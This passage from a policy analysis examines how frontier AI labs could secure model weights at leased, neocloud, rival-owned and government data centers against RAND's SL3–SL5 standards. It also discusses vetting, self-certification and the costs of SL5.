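A hyperscaler's campus could meet more of the requirements. A contract can reserve whole halls, which would satisfy RAND's requirement for a separate room. Because New Carlisle is still growing, Anthropic might be able to have the later buildings constructed to ICD 705. AWS already runs air-gapped regions with cleared staff, so it has the necessary experience. Persuading Amazon to let a customer's employees escort its technicians would be the hard part.

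When hyperscaler equipment is in a customer's building, the lab would need the customer to build a secure room and accept the lab's guards. A bank that bought the system to keep control of its own data is unlikely to agree. In its SL5 measures, RAND assumes that models on customers' premises run inside specialized tamper-proof devices, but in 2024 it knew of no such device. For now, the lab's best protection is choosing which models to offer there.

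Frontier labs already get read-only access terms in their contracts with neoclouds. The rule on guards is harder to meet because the landlord often supplies them, as Applied Digital does for CoreWeave. Thiergart and colleagues want each contractor to pass the lab's security requirements on to its subcontractors. A neocloud can easily do this before it signs its own lease, but afterward the landlord can refuse or charge for it.

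Security certificates don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared common standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models, and found that the standards weren't designed for such sites. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model. A landlord could hold every certificate SF Compute asks for and still fail to meet RAND's SL3. The foundation also recommends treating the management plane as the most sensitive network on the site, and at a neocloud that network belongs to the provider.

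A lab that leases its own hall can disconnect the network, install the bandwidth limiter and decide who logs in without asking anyone. It can post its own guards at the hall doors if the lease allows, which should make SL3 achievable. Shielding an existing hall would need construction and probably the landlord's consent. The landlord's cooling technicians would need an escort at any hour. The draft does not settle how much separate secure areas can share power, cooling and fire suppression, and tenants in a multi-tenant building share all three.

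Build-to-suit sites best fit the construction rules, since the draft calls for shielding to be designed in from the start wherever possible. ICD 705 requires a response to alarms within five minutes if secrets are accessible outside locked containers. A few sheriff's deputies in a rural county couldn't guarantee that, so the lab would need armed guards on site. It would also need the landlord's operating staff to accept vetting or escorts, and a landlord like Theseus, which exists partly to operate the sites, may not welcome either.

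When a lab runs its own campus, no landlord or operator can refuse its security requirements, but the lab still has to accept the delays they cause. Thiergart and colleagues want critical hardware physically inspected before its first use, which would be hard to do at the pace xAI filled Colossus 1. A converted factory is also a poor starting point for an unbroken barrier.

A rival's campus is technically similar to a neocloud's, but the outsider with access is a competitor. The lab may have more influence than this suggests. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from those rentals. Refusing reasonable security terms would therefore be costly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data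 centers because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX therefore has less reason to want that site back for Grok. Neither fact shows which terms Anthropic obtained.

A government-owned site could meet the vetting and building rules most fully, but the standard operating contract doesn't suit a lab that runs a commercial service.

### One lab with three sites

A hypothetical lab called Larkfield trains its model on a campus run by a hyperscaler, using chips the hyperscaler designed. It serves customers from a neocloud, which rents its building from a landlord, and from a campus that belongs to a rival lab. Both serving sites use Nvidia chips.

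| | Training campus | Neocloud | Rival's site | Outside companies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Hyperscaler | Neocloud, landlord | Rival | 4 |
| Firmware | Hyperscaler | Neocloud, Nvidia | Rival, Nvidia | 4 |
| Management plane | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Rival | 3 |

Five outside companies each hold at least one of the three controls, not counting cleaners, builders and the makers of other parts. Larkfield has its own accounts at every site but doesn't fully hold any of the controls.

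Suppose the training campus reaches SL4, the rival's site SL3 and the neocloud SL2. All three sites hold the same finished model, so a criminal syndicate that couldn't get into the campus could try the neocloud. The model is therefore protected only at SL2, however much Larkfield spends on the campus.

For example, if the annual chance of theft were 1% at the campus, 3% at the rival's site and 5% at the neocloud, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 8.8%. Making the campus perfectly secure would lower it only to 7.9%. Halving the risk at the neocloud would lower it to 6.4%.

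The extra sites do help security somewhat, because no single provider can shut the lab down. If the rival withdrew its capacity, Larkfield could keep serving customers from other sites. Under pressure to grow, Larkfield may also have no other way to get enough chips.

Larkfield can limit the damage by choosing which models to run at each site. The SL5 draft applies only to models that the lab designates as needing that protection, so Larkfield could keep its strongest model at the campus and serve smaller or older ones from the other two sites. It could not then sell the strongest model widely, although that is probably the one customers most want. RAND's rule that senior staff approve every full copy would at least make someone accountable for the decision.

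Larkfield would still not meet the SL5 draft if it served the strongest model from the campus. The draft prohibits external connections to the network where the protected models run, and users outside the campus would need to connect to that network.

### What labs promise about partners' copies

In their published commitments, labs say more about which attackers they hope to stop than about which company's staff can reach the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The first group's promise corresponds roughly to SL3. The natural reading is that it covers every copy of the weights, including those on a partner's machines, and that the partner's technicians count as insiders.

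A lab's general promise to secure its models doesn't show whether it has checked its partners. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The pledge takes effect only if the developer sees evidence that its models have become dangerous in specified ways. It mentions strong authentication and limits on who can reach the training systems, code and weights. A lab can apply those measures to its own employees, but the passage doesn't cover a landlord's guards or a neocloud's BMC passwords. The reviewers gave the pledge no credit for measurable security thresholds because it contains no figures.

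Amazon says AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, which is some evidence that labs impose rules on partners. Without the text of those requirements, outsiders can't tell whether they resemble SL2 or SL4. A more useful public commitment would state the security level the lab requires at every site holding a given model, whether the lab has audited each operator, and what it does if one fails. Publishing a full list of sites would help thieves, but a lab could give the list to an auditor.

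### Doubts about private vetting and self-certification

Even a lab that controlled all its sites might not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the vetting they propose as the best a private company can do to imitate government clearances, and call it inherently limited. A company can interview references and search lawful sources, but it can't consult intelligence files about a candidate's foreign contacts. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to screen people well enough.

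The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring the draft requires. In her talk, Thiergart called US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry and said that some critical technical staff who aren't citizens might be irreplaceable. Government help would therefore have to differ from an ordinary clearance.

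Certification has a similar weakness, because under the draft the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager decides whether a building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". RAND, however, doesn't consider government accreditation necessary even at SL5.

The history of Y-12 is a reason to worry, since federal officials there relied on contractors to assess themselves. A security officer whose employer is losing money on an idle building will also feel pressure to approve it. The conflict is more awkward on a rented site, where the operator's security manager might be certifying the building for a customer whose rent pays their salary. An independent inspector, even one from a private company, would reduce this conflict if allowed to test the site without warning.

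### Whether SL5 is worth its cost now

Critics can fairly argue that SL5 would slow labs down too much to be justified for today's models. Thiergart said that splitting information up as strictly as US secret programs do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few frontier engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. The draft also bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, and RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools fail even its SL3 rules because they give researchers full access to the weights. At SL5, RAND also expects a lab to leave a system down rather than break a security rule to repair it. A lab that accepted all these restrictions alone could fall behind its competitors.

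The benefit may also be short-lived. If other countries' labs are close behind, or publish comparable weights themselves, a stolen model gives the thief only a few months' advantage. Thiergart replies that a close race makes sabotage more tempting, because damaging a leader's training run could decide the outcome, and that countries other than China also have reasons to attack. This is a good argument for guarding training sites, but a weaker one for applying SL5 to every copy that serves customers, since a damaged copy is easy to replace.

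The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its own successor within one to two years. On those timelines, the need could arise before a building designed today is finished. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their current path will probably not reach SL5 before such automation arrives.

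The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to, which would let them postpone most of the daily restrictions. A lab that has prepared can air-gap its network, vet more staff and ban phones later, but it has to build in thick walls, shielding and cable routes from the start. A sensible compromise for a new training campus is to build to SL5 now and operate at SL3 or SL4 until its models justify stricter security.

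A lab can change the security rules on its own campus whenever it likes, but on someone else's it needs a contract that already gives it the right to bring in its own guards, remove the operator's staff and cut outside connections. Anthropic's lease at Hawesville runs for 20 years, so if it did not negotiate one of these rights at the start, it would have to persuade a landlord who has little need to agree.
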